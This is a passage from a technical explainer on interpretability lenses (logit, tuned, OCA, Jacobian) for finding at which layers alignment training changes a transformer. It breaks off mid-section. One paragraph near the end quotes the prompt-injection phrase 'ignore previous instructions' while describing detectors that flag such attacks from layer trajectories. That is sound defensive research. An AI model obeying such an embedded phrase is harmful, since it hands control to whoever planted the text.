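# Locating Where Alignment Training Acts in a Transformer by Reading Its Layers

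## The residual stream and five meanings of where training acts

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network that passes text through a stack of layers (often several dozen) and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers first train the network to continue ordinary writing, then train it further to follow instructions, answer in the way people prefer and decline harmful requests. This further training, called alignment training, adjusts the same weights as the original training did. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Anyone who has the weights from before and after alignment training can run both versions of the network, record what every layer produces, and investigate at which depth the alignment training acts.

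Published answers to where alignment training acts range from the first few layers to the last ones. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it arises because researchers use "where" for at least five measurements, which can give different results for the same network.

### A running sum of layer outputs

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one: a list of numbers, hundreds of them in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one. From then on every token position has its own vector, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. With $h_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$ and $u_\ell$ for the update that layer $\ell$ adds,

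$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + u_\ell, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_L = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_L .$$

The final vector is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added. Researchers say a layer "reads" the stream when it takes the vector as input and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

Each update has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions: for each token it computes how much weight to give to every earlier token, mixes their vectors in those proportions and adds the result. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds what comes out. The MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it, so in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on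 the internals of neural networks,

$$u_\ell = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big).$$

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which is applied to the vector before each block processes it. For a fixed input, as Barez and colleagues explain, this does little more than rescale the vector, so the additive picture still holds.

Because layers only add to the residual stream, whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few components do this, but by default the information persists. A change that training makes at layer 5 can therefore stay in the stream unused for twenty layers before any component reads it.

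After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logit margin, and the ratio of their probabilities is $e$ to the power of that margin. A margin of 1.5 makes one token about 4.5 times as probable as the other.

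According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the residual stream at the first layer holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, a single matrix multiplication is enough to turn the stream into a prediction. The sequence of vectors between these two layers is called the trajectory. Researchers can compare trajectories directly or use a lens, which decodes an intermediate vector into tokens.

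Models differ in how many layers they have, so researchers often give a layer's position as its relative depth, the layer number divided by the total. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Similar effects sometimes appear at similar relative depths across models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) traced preferences about time through nine models of the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, by copying internal states from one run into another. In every model, the copied state passed half of its full effect at a relative depth of about 0.65 to 0.70 and reached its full effect by 0.8. This result covers only one behaviour in one family, and layers at the same relative depth may not do the same job in models of different design.

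### From base model to aligned model

Pretraining is the long first stage. The model processes trillions of tokens (up to 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI), and after each batch an optimiser adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions rather than an answer.

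Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the objective and changes the data: the model now trains on example requests with good responses.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's choices between pairs of responses. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

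Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same sort of pairs without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Many recent recipes add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this stage as replacing the reward model with a fixed rule, such as checking a maths answer against the known solution.

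LoRA can carry out any of these stages while training far fewer parameters. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a low-rank addition $BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

All these methods start from the base model's weights and adjust them, so the base and aligned models share an architecture and, roughly, a coordinate system. It therefore makes sense to subtract one model's vector from the other's or to insert a layer of one into the other. Two networks trained separately from scratch would not share a coordinate system because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves a model's behaviour unchanged.

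### What else differs between the two

An aligned checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at some point in training) almost never differs from its base in safety training alone. For example, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and released the weights after each stage. Safety was one of their target skills, alongside knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. In the 405-billion-parameter version, the step from SFT to DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 30.4 to 49.8, while the average safety score fell from 87.7 to 85.5. Comparing the layers of those two checkpoints would therefore mostly show changes other than the model learning to refuse.

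Training mixtures also show that much of SFT can be unrelated to safety. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists about 5.27 million SFT examples, of which 51 percent are mathematics and code and 12.7 percent are general conversation and instruction following. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese models, lists no safety category in its SFT mixture, although 1.6 percent of the tokens are preferred responses taken from preference data. The 28,437 pairs labeled "harmful" and "harmless" are used in the preference stage that follows. One can therefore learn almost nothing about safety by comparing the base and SFT checkpoints of a model trained this way.

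The base model is not a clean control either. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, still part of the base model's training, that deliberately includes instruction data and step-by-step reasoning traces to prepare the model for later training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) moves safety data into that stage, before any SFT. If the base model has already had some of the alignment training, comparing it with the final model will understate the effect of that training and may locate the effect at the wrong depth.

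The weight changes from one training stage can also hide those from another. In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) measured the direction of weight changes in the query and key matrices, the parts of attention that decide which tokens to look at. They calculated the share of each change that lies along the 50 main directions of the layer's input, then divided it by the share a random change would have. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the ratio for DPO alone was 2.67, which they found by subtracting the SFT weights from the DPO weights. Measured from the base model, the ratio was 1.71 after SFT and 1.70 after DPO, because the larger SFT change masked the DPO change and made DPO appear to have little effect.

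A difference between a base and an aligned model at layer 20 could come from refusal training, chat formatting, maths practice, or the length of the extra training. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) lists data, objective, update size and training history as factors that vary together across released models. Researchers can separate these factors by training matched pairs of models that differ in one respect. *Safety Mid-Training* includes a suitable pair of fine-tuning mixtures, one with 10,000 safety prompts and no general ones, and the other with 10,000 general prompts and no safety ones. The paper uses them to test whether earlier safety training survives, but a researcher could also use them to compare layers with the safety data as the main variable. Most published layer comparisons use released checkpoints instead, so their results apply to post-training as a whole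 unless the prompts or controls narrow them down.

### Five questions about "where"

Even with a perfectly matched pair, "where does the training act?" could mean any of these:

1. *Weights.* Which parameters did training change?
2. *States.* At which layers does the residual stream differ when both models process the same input?
3. *Predictions.* If one decodes the stream into tokens after every layer, at which layer does the decoded prediction first differ?
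4. *Swaps.* Which layer's weights or states, moved from one model into the other, change what the other model does?
5. *Independence.* Does the change at that layer still work when the rest of the network comes from the base model?

A small made-up network shows how much the answers can differ. It has four layers, one token position and a stream of three coordinates that start at zero. The unembedding reads the score of "Sure" from the first coordinate and the score of "Sorry" from the second, and ignores the third. In the base model, layer 1 adds 1 to the first coordinate, layer 2 adds nothing, layer 3 adds 0.5 to the first coordinate, and layer 4 adds three times the third coordinate to the second. The third coordinate is always zero in the base model, so layer 4 adds nothing. Training then changes only layer 2, which now adds 1 to the third coordinate.

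| After layer | Base stream | Margin, "Sure" over "Sorry" | Trained stream | Margin, "Sure" over "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0, 0) | 1.5 | (1.5, 0, 1) | 1.5 |
| 4 | (1.5, 0, 0) | 1.5 | (1.5, 3, 1) | −1.5 |

The base model starts its answer with "Sure" and the trained model with "Sorry".

Judged by weights, training acted only at layer 2. Real training is less tidy, and Ruscio and Thompson found that alignment changed every matrix they measured. They also found that training different matrices could produce much of the same improvement. When they confined LoRA to one group of matrices at a time, with equal numbers of trainable parameters, adapters on the matrices that write to the stream cut the loss on held-out SFT data by 0.244 nats (the natural-log unit of loss), against 0.248 for adapters everywhere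 and 0.205 for adapters on the query and key matrices alone. Something similar holds for depth. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the most aggressive change in the top layers, yet tuning only the middle of the stack, from 20 to 80 percent of the depth, beat full-depth tuning by as much as 10.2 percent on a test of school mathematics.

The states differ from layer 2 onward. The distance between the two streams is 0 after layer 1, then 1, 1 and about 3.2. It is largest after layer 4, which amplifies the difference it receives even though training never changed its weights. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, found that the change in internal states grew toward the output in 189 of 190 standard fine-tuning runs. That pattern could come from heavy retraining of the late layers, or from late layers passing on and enlarging changes that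 began in earlier ones. Comparing each layer's own update instead of the accumulated stream helps a little. In the toy network, the updates differ at layers 2 and 4 but not at layer 3, though this comparison doesn't show which of those two layers training changed.

The two models' decoded predictions first differ at layer 4. Their margins are identical after layers 2 and 3 because the new information sits in a coordinate that the unembedding does not read. A researcher who had only the decoded predictions would report that the models agree for three quarters of the depth and that refusal happens at the end. That would be correct about when the refusal token appears but wrong about where the training acts. Real unembeddings do not ignore a coordinate outright, but they weight some directions far more heavily than others, and the changes from alignment training are only slightly concentrated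 in those directions. Ruscio and Thompson found that, in the matrices that write to the stream, the share of the change along the 50 directions the unembedding amplifies most was only 1.10 times what would be expected by chance.

The result of a swap depends on what one moves. Copying the trained layer 2 into the base model lowers the margin to −1.5, while copying any other layer has no effect, since the other layers are identical in both models. Replacing the late stack, meaning all layers from some boundary to the end, flips the answer if the stack includes layer 2 and does nothing otherwise. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps hidden states instead of weights between a base and a preference-tuned model. It replaces the hidden states at one layer of one model with the other's, lets the remaining layers run, and measures how far the preference for the better response moves. Applied to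 the toy network, this procedure gives no effect at layer 1 and the full effect at layers 2, 3 and 4. Layer 3 would look as important as layer 2, though it has no part in the refusal, because its output contains the third coordinate, like any state the information passes through.

The last meaning is independence. The change in layer 2 needs no other change, because it works inside an otherwise untouched base model. It does need layer 4, since switching that layer off removes the refusal, but layer 4 was already in the base model. Depending on an existing layer is easy to confuse with depending on another trained change, and a small variation on the example separates them. Suppose that layer 4 of the base model writes nothing, and that training adds both the new layer 2 and the rule in layer 4 that triples the third coordinate. The finished model behaves exactly as before. But adding only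 the trained layer 2 now leaves the base model at 1.5, because nothing reads the third coordinate, and adding only the trained layer 4 also leaves it at 1.5, because that coordinate has nothing in it to read. Adding both gives −1.5. Zhou designed a test for this situation in real models, which measures the effect of the trained late stack first on top of the base model's earlier layers and then on top of the trained ones.

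*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides a real case in which different meanings of "where" give different answers. Laubrock asked open models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. SFT had made two of the models worse at this on summaries of textbook chapters. Transferring early layers from the fine-tuned model into the base model was enough to reproduce the decline. From the middle of the network onward, swapping the states at the text's own tokens transferred none of the decline, while swapping those at the tokens after it, which contain the question and the cue for the answer, did transfer it. The early-layer result therefore may not reflect a change in how the network takes in the text. The toy network could not show this difference between token positions because it has only one, but a full account of where training acts must include position in the prompt as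 well as layer. Laubrock also does not conclude from the swap of early layers that they compute the difference, since the swap shows only that they suffice to carry it into another network. In the toy network, layer 2 suffices to carry the difference, but layer 4 produces the "Sorry".

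## The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens treats the residual stream after any layer $\ell$ as if it were the final one and turns it into a prediction in the usual way:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's final normalisation. The formula has no parameters to train. $p_\ell$ is the prediction the model would make if every layer after $\ell$ added nothing to the residual stream.

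The blogger nostalgebraist proposed the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* and tried it mainly on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The decoded tokens tended to go from nonsense in the very early layers, to words of the right part of speech or style, to good guesses, though some of these phases were sometimes missing. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the decoded continuation was "oreceptor" partway through the stack and "oregressive" in later layers. When a sentence repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top guess only in the last few layers. The depth at which a prediction appears therefore varies a good deal from token to token, even within one model.

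### Statistics of a trajectory

Applying the lens after every layer gives a sequence of distributions, $p_1$ to $p_L$. The top token at each layer is easiest to plot, but it omits most of the information, so researchers also compute several numbers from the distributions.

The entropy, $H(p_\ell) = -\sum_i p_\ell(i)\log_2 p_\ell(i)$, measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 0 bits when one token has all the probability, and 15.6 bits when all of GPT-2's tokens are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the final prediction,

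$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,p_\ell) = \sum_i p_L(i)\log_2\frac{p_L(i)}{p_\ell(i)},$$

measures how poorly the decoded distribution stands in for the model's real output, and is zero when the two are identical. The rank of a chosen token is its place in the vocabulary when one sorts all tokens by score. Researchers who care about two particular tokens can also follow the logit margin between them.

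The commitment layer is the layer from which the decoded prediction no longer changes. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, apply this definition to the top token and call the result the prediction depth. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, instead tracks the preference between two candidate answers and records the last relative depth at which it disagrees with the final output. The two rules can give different layers for the same prompt, because a third token may still rank first after the preference between the two candidates has settled.

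Here is a made-up trajectory for a model with four layers and three tokens:

| After layer | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "I" | Entropy (bits) | KL from final (bits) | Rank of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.49 | 1.21 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.87 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0 | 1 |

The commitment layer is 3. It can't be identified from entropy, which is the same at layers 2 and 3 even though the top token switches from "Sure" to "Sorry".

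KL divergence also needs some care, because swapping the two distributions changes its value. How sudden a change across layers looks depends partly on whether it is measured from the input or from the final output. In GPT-2, the divergence from the final output fell sharply after the first layer, and nostalgebraist at first concluded that the model discards the input token at once. Readers suggested measuring the divergence from the input instead. The jump was then far smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000.

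### Where shared coordinates fail

The logit lens depends on every layer representing the next token in the coordinates the unembedding uses, but the architecture does not guarantee this. nostalgebraist pointed out that a network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then return gibberish. nostalgebraist also gave two reasons why real models might mostly avoid this. Layers add to the residual stream, so the coordinates stay the same by default. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

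The logit lens works poorly on some models. Belrose and colleagues found no plausible predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top decoded token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next token. An earlier fix by nostalgebraist, which keeps the model's last layer as part of the lens, only partly helped with GPT-Neo.

The logit lens can be biased even where the decoded tokens look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged each layer's decoded distributions over many texts and compared the result with the average final distribution. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and its 12-billion-parameter relative differ by only 0.0068 bits. A lens this biased systematically assigns too little probability to some tokens, whatever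 the prompt. If one of them becomes more probable in the later layers, the rise may reflect a decrease in the lens's bias rather than anything the model has computed from the text.

### One learned map per layer

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, repairs the formula in two steps. The model's actual output, written in terms of an intermediate vector, is

$$p_L = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h_\ell + u_{\ell+1} + \dots + u_L\big)\Big),$$

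and the logit lens sets all the later updates to zero. But those updates are not zero on average. The model may rely on their average as a constant offset, so the first repair replaces their sum with a learned constant vector $b_\ell$.

The second repair deals with drifting coordinates. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of the residual stream at different layers, which record which directions vary and how they vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less alike their covariances. A few dimensions with enormous variance also appear partway up the stack; in Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two of them. A learned matrix $A_\ell$ translates the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer:

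$$\tilde p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,\tilde p_\ell)$, averaged over ordinary text. Each matrix starts as the identity and each offset at zero, so every tuned lens begins as a logit lens. The original recipe uses 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 65 million tokens in all. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) follows this recipe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen3-8B.

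The choice of lens can shift the apparent location of processing by several layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that the raw lens decoded middle layers with an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 with one learned linear map. When the model completed a pair of opposites such as "best" and "worst", the raw lens showed the relevant processing only at layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed it six layers earlier.

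Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens in 2023 on models of up to 20 billion parameters. Its predictions had lower perplexity than the logit lens's throughout, meaning they gave more probability to the actual next tokens. The tuned lens was also much less biased.

The team also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model, which good predictions alone would not show. They searched for the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed each one from the model itself and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from unrelated text and compared the directions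 in which the two outputs changed. These were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

Prediction depth, the layer at which a model settles on its answer, gave some outside support for the tuned lens. In Pythia 12B, questions that settled in later layers under the tuned lens also tended to be those the model settled later in training. This correlation was positive on all eleven tasks for which correlations were reported, but with the logit lens it was negative on two of them.

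If a base model and an aligned model are each read with their own lens, some of the difference between their trajectories may come from the lenses. Belrose and colleagues tested whether one lens could be used for both. They took the maps they had trained on LLaMA 13B and applied them to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, keeping Vicuna's own unembedding. On a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, the LLaMA maps did as well as maps trained on Vicuna. On general web text they were worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. These results support sharing a lens, but they are averages over all tokens, and refusals depend on a handful of tokens at the start of a reply. Training a lens only on a base model also does not fit it to directions that only the aligned model uses.

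A tuned lens does not always improve on the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the image tokens of four vision-language models, and the share of interpretable readings rose by 1.8 percentage points in one model and fell in the other three.

### Answers the model has not reached yet

The main objection to the tuned lens is that it is trained to predict the last layer's output, so the map for layer 5 can use anything in the layer-5 vector that helps with that prediction. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, the layer-5 vector contains "capital" and "France", and the model looks up "Paris" at layer 20. The map can learn that this combination usually leads to "Paris" and do the lookup itself, decoding "Paris" at layer 5. Similarly, a tuned lens on the four-layer network described earlier could learn to copy the third coordinate into the second, and would then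 decode "Sorry" at layer 2 instead of layer 4.

Barez and colleagues conclude from recent evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. This matters more for locating training than for most other uses, because the aim is to find the depth at which training acts. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) keeps to the logit lens because it looks for two hidden numbers that a model has to add without writing them down, and a lens trained to reproduce the output would favour their sum. The logit lens found the first number in 78.7 percent of the problems that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, and the second in 57.8 percent, each at its best layer and position.

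The usual defence of the tuned lens is that it is trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct answers. Belrose and colleagues argue that this training therefore does not push the lens to learn more than the model has learned, and *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) contrasts it for this reason with a lens trained on the ground truth, which has no such guarantee. The argument is sound for the model as a whole, because training does not reward the lens for supplying an answer the model never gives. It does not cover individual layers, because the output used to train the lens at layer 5 already reflects the computation of every later layer.

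One can test for this leak by changing the lens's training text. Deng studied prompts on which a model's middle layers lean towards the wrong answer. The effect shrank under a tuned lens trained on text similar to those prompts and returned under one trained on general text, which suggests that the first lens had learned to correct the effect it was meant to measure. General text is safer, but it also contains many facts about capitals. Using the raw lens instead is risky too, since Deng found that it greatly overstated the effect in Llama.

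A different defence is to replace the learned map with the model's own remaining layers, cut off from the rest of the prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes such a lens, called the optimal constant attention (OCA) lens. From layer $\ell+1$ onward, it replaces the attention output at the last token position with a constant vector for each layer, trained to keep the final prediction as close as possible to the model's original one. The MLP blocks run as usual. Training the constants is the "optimal ablation" of the title. Using zero or an average instead can disrupt the later layers, and the resulting damage would look like missing information.

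Since only attention moves information between positions, what the OCA lens decodes must depend on information that had reached the last position by layer $\ell$. The lens also has few parameters with which to learn shortcuts. In GPT-2-XL, the 48-layer model that nostalgebraist examined, it has at most about 77,000 trained parameters, whereas a single tuned-lens matrix has 2.56 million.

In that model, the OCA lens's loss against the full model's predictions dropped below 0.01 around layer 35. The tuned lens's loss did not fall that low even at the last layer. Li and Janson also repeated the two causal comparisons with modified interventions, checking whether the lens and the model respond to the same changes by similar amounts and in similar directions. The OCA lens scored significantly better on both at every layer. Li and Janson suggest that a trained map can use directions that only predict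 information that a later attention layer will add.

The layer-35 result shows only that the last position has received the necessary context by that layer. The lens still runs the MLP blocks of the remaining layers, so the answer itself may not exist yet at layer 35. Similarly, an OCA lens on an aligned model could show by which layer the last position has received everything it needs for a refusal, but the model might compute the refusal in later layers.

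### Steering as a test of the lenses

If lens readings reflect something real about a layer, they should help predict the effects of intervening there. Steering, a common intervention, adds a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer to shift the output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) computed the logit lens's accuracy at each layer, which is the share of prompts where the top decoded token is the right answer. The steering vector was the average state on prompts with a chosen answer minus the average state on other prompts. Billa added this vector to the states on the other prompts and recorded how much the chosen answer's probability rose.

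In five models of up to 8 billion parameters, a concept's peak lens accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its strongest steering effect, across 24 concepts with two possible answers each. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Without them, it was only 0.50 to 0.52 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but still 0.84 to 0.93 in two Qwen models and Llama-8B. The controlled design also mattered, since an earlier comparison that mixed prompt formats and numbers of possible answers found a correlation of 0.18, which was not significant.

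The lens was useful for choosing layers as well. Lens accuracy and steering effects both rise with depth, which could produce a correlation by itself, but a partial correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for the layer number. On Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, Billa then compared the layers that the raw and tuned lenses picked out with the best layer from an exhaustive search:

| Task | Best layer | Raw lens's layer | Share of best effect | Tuned lens's layer | Share of best effect |
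|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 25 | −2% |
| Sequences | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 47% |
| Word changes | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | 22 | 88% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 22 | 100% |

The logit lens does better than the tuned lens on four of the five tasks. Billa attributes this to the steering vector passing through the model's ordinary unembedding without a learned correction, so the uncorrected lens measures the relevant effect. Billa recommends the tuned lens for finding the layer where a concept first becomes decodable.

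Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found many cases that do not fit this rule. Nadaf computed function vectors by subtracting a model's average state on prompts with no examples from its average state on prompts with fifteen worked examples of a task. Steering adds this vector to make the model perform the task without examples. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the correct answer almost never appeared among the logit lens's top ten tokens at any layer. In 3 others, the answer was decodable but steering failed. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas the answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32.

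A tuned lens did not close 93 percent of such gaps. Nadaf's version could only scale and shift each coordinate, so a full tuned lens, which can also rotate them, might have done better. A small nonlinear classifier recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, and no decoder Nadaf tried could account for the other 5.

The two results are compatible because Billa's vectors point towards particular answer tokens, while Nadaf's seem to carry an instruction that later layers execute. An instruction vector need not resemble the answer. Refusal may be closer to this second kind, since Billa could steer refusal at the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but steering factual concepts at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B had no effect. So if a lens shows no refusal tokens at some layer, that is weak evidence that an intervention there would fail.

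### Trained lenses on larger models

A tuned-lens matrix grows with the square of the model's width, so one matrix per layer would take 33.8 billion parameters for Llama-3.1-405B. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) restrict each matrix to the identity plus a low-rank addition, as LoRA does, which reduces the total to 266 million. They also save memory by computing the KL divergence from a subset of the vocabulary. They ran only eight training steps on Llama-3.1-405B, enough to show that the method fits on existing hardware. On LLaMA-3.3-70B, they trained 482 lenses, about six per layer, to decode attention and MLP activations as well as the residual stream.

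In GPT-2 Small, a smaller rank-64 lens and a full tuned lens, both trained toward the same target, gave the same top token 88.8 percent of the time at the last layer but only 56.7 percent at the first. A claim that relies on the token decoded from an early layer should therefore hold for more than one lens.

The low-rank lenses still work well in some applications. Belrose and colleagues had shown that hiding an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" in a prompt changes the trajectory, and that an outlier detector fitted to normal trajectories can catch the change. On the five tasks where that method had worked best, the low-rank lenses separated attacked from clean prompts almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.997 out of 1. The lenses also helped to choose the layer at which to insert a missing fact into a chain of reasoning. Inserting the fact at the chosen layer achieved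 61 percent of the largest possible gain in an 8-billion-parameter model and 82 percent in a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 34 and 66 percent for always using the final layer.

The experiment on toxic language gave a different result. Pettyjohn and colleagues ranked six types of component in the 8-billion-parameter model by how many toxic tokens the lenses decoded from them. They then subtracted a toxicity direction from each type and ranked the types by how much this reduced toxicity. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.43, which could easily be chance with six data points. But the individual results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the best components to modify are those from which the lenses decode the most toxic tokens. The lenses decoded the fewest from MLP outputs, yet modifying MLP outputs reduced toxicity the most. MLP inputs ranked high, and modifying them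 made the model's text more toxic.

### Decodable information and information the model uses

A model does not necessarily use the information that a lens can decode. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed vision-language models an image and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. Simple classifiers could predict the colours, materials and number of the other objects from the residual stream with almost perfect accuracy, although the answer required none of this information. Much of it even survived in the tuned-lens trajectory of the scores for just two tokens, "Yes" and "No".

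In Billa's steering experiments, classifiers trained separately for each layer all identified the concept with more than 93 percent accuracy, even at early layers where steering had no effect. *PatchLens* (2026) also points out that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by the final layer, because later layers can overwrite it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore treats a successful logit-lens reading as "representational rather than causal evidence".

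Testing whether the model uses what the lens decodes requires changing the state and observing the output. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which patched a model's states one layer at a time across 32 layers, notes that patching a single layer can miss information the model uses if many layers hold copies of it. For example, if "Sorry" becomes decodable at layer 18 of an aligned model and replacing the state there changes nothing, the refusal may still depend on that information, which another layer could supply.

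## The Jacobian lens and Patchscopes

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is built from the effects of small changes to the state it decodes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They also used it to compare a base model with its post-trained version.

### From a small change to a list of words

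Take the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$ and add a tiny vector $\delta$ to it. The later layers carry the change forward and attention spreads it, so the final state changes at position $t$ and possibly at every later position $t'$. For a small enough $\delta$, the change is a matrix times $\delta$:

$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta .$$

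This matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian. Because the layers are nonlinear, it differs from prompt to prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average it over the starting positions, over the present and all later positions, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The result is one square matrix per layer. To decode a state, one multiplies it by this matrix, then normalises and unembeds as usual:

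$$p^{J}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

For each prompt, fitting the lens takes one backward pass (the procedure that computes derivatives) per coordinate of the residual stream. This takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once per model, and lenses fitted on as few as 10 prompts beat the other two at finding intermediate concepts. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the published code differs slightly from the formula. It sums over the later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their states are atypical.

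The four-layer toy network shows how this can help locate where training acted. Training made layer 2 write 1 into the third coordinate, and layer 4 adds three times that coordinate to the score of "Sorry". Multiplying the trained model's state after layer 2, (1, 0, 1), by the Jacobian gives (1, 3, 1), so the J-lens decodes "Sorry" at layer 2. The logit lens decodes it only at layer 4. After layer 1 the state is still (1, 0, 0), and both lenses decode "Sure". The J-lens therefore identifies the layer that training changed, although the model does not compute the refusal until layer 4.

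### What the model could say and what it will say next

A tuned lens learns to predict the model's next token, while the J-lens estimates which words a state would make more likely, either immediately or later in the text, on average across many contexts.

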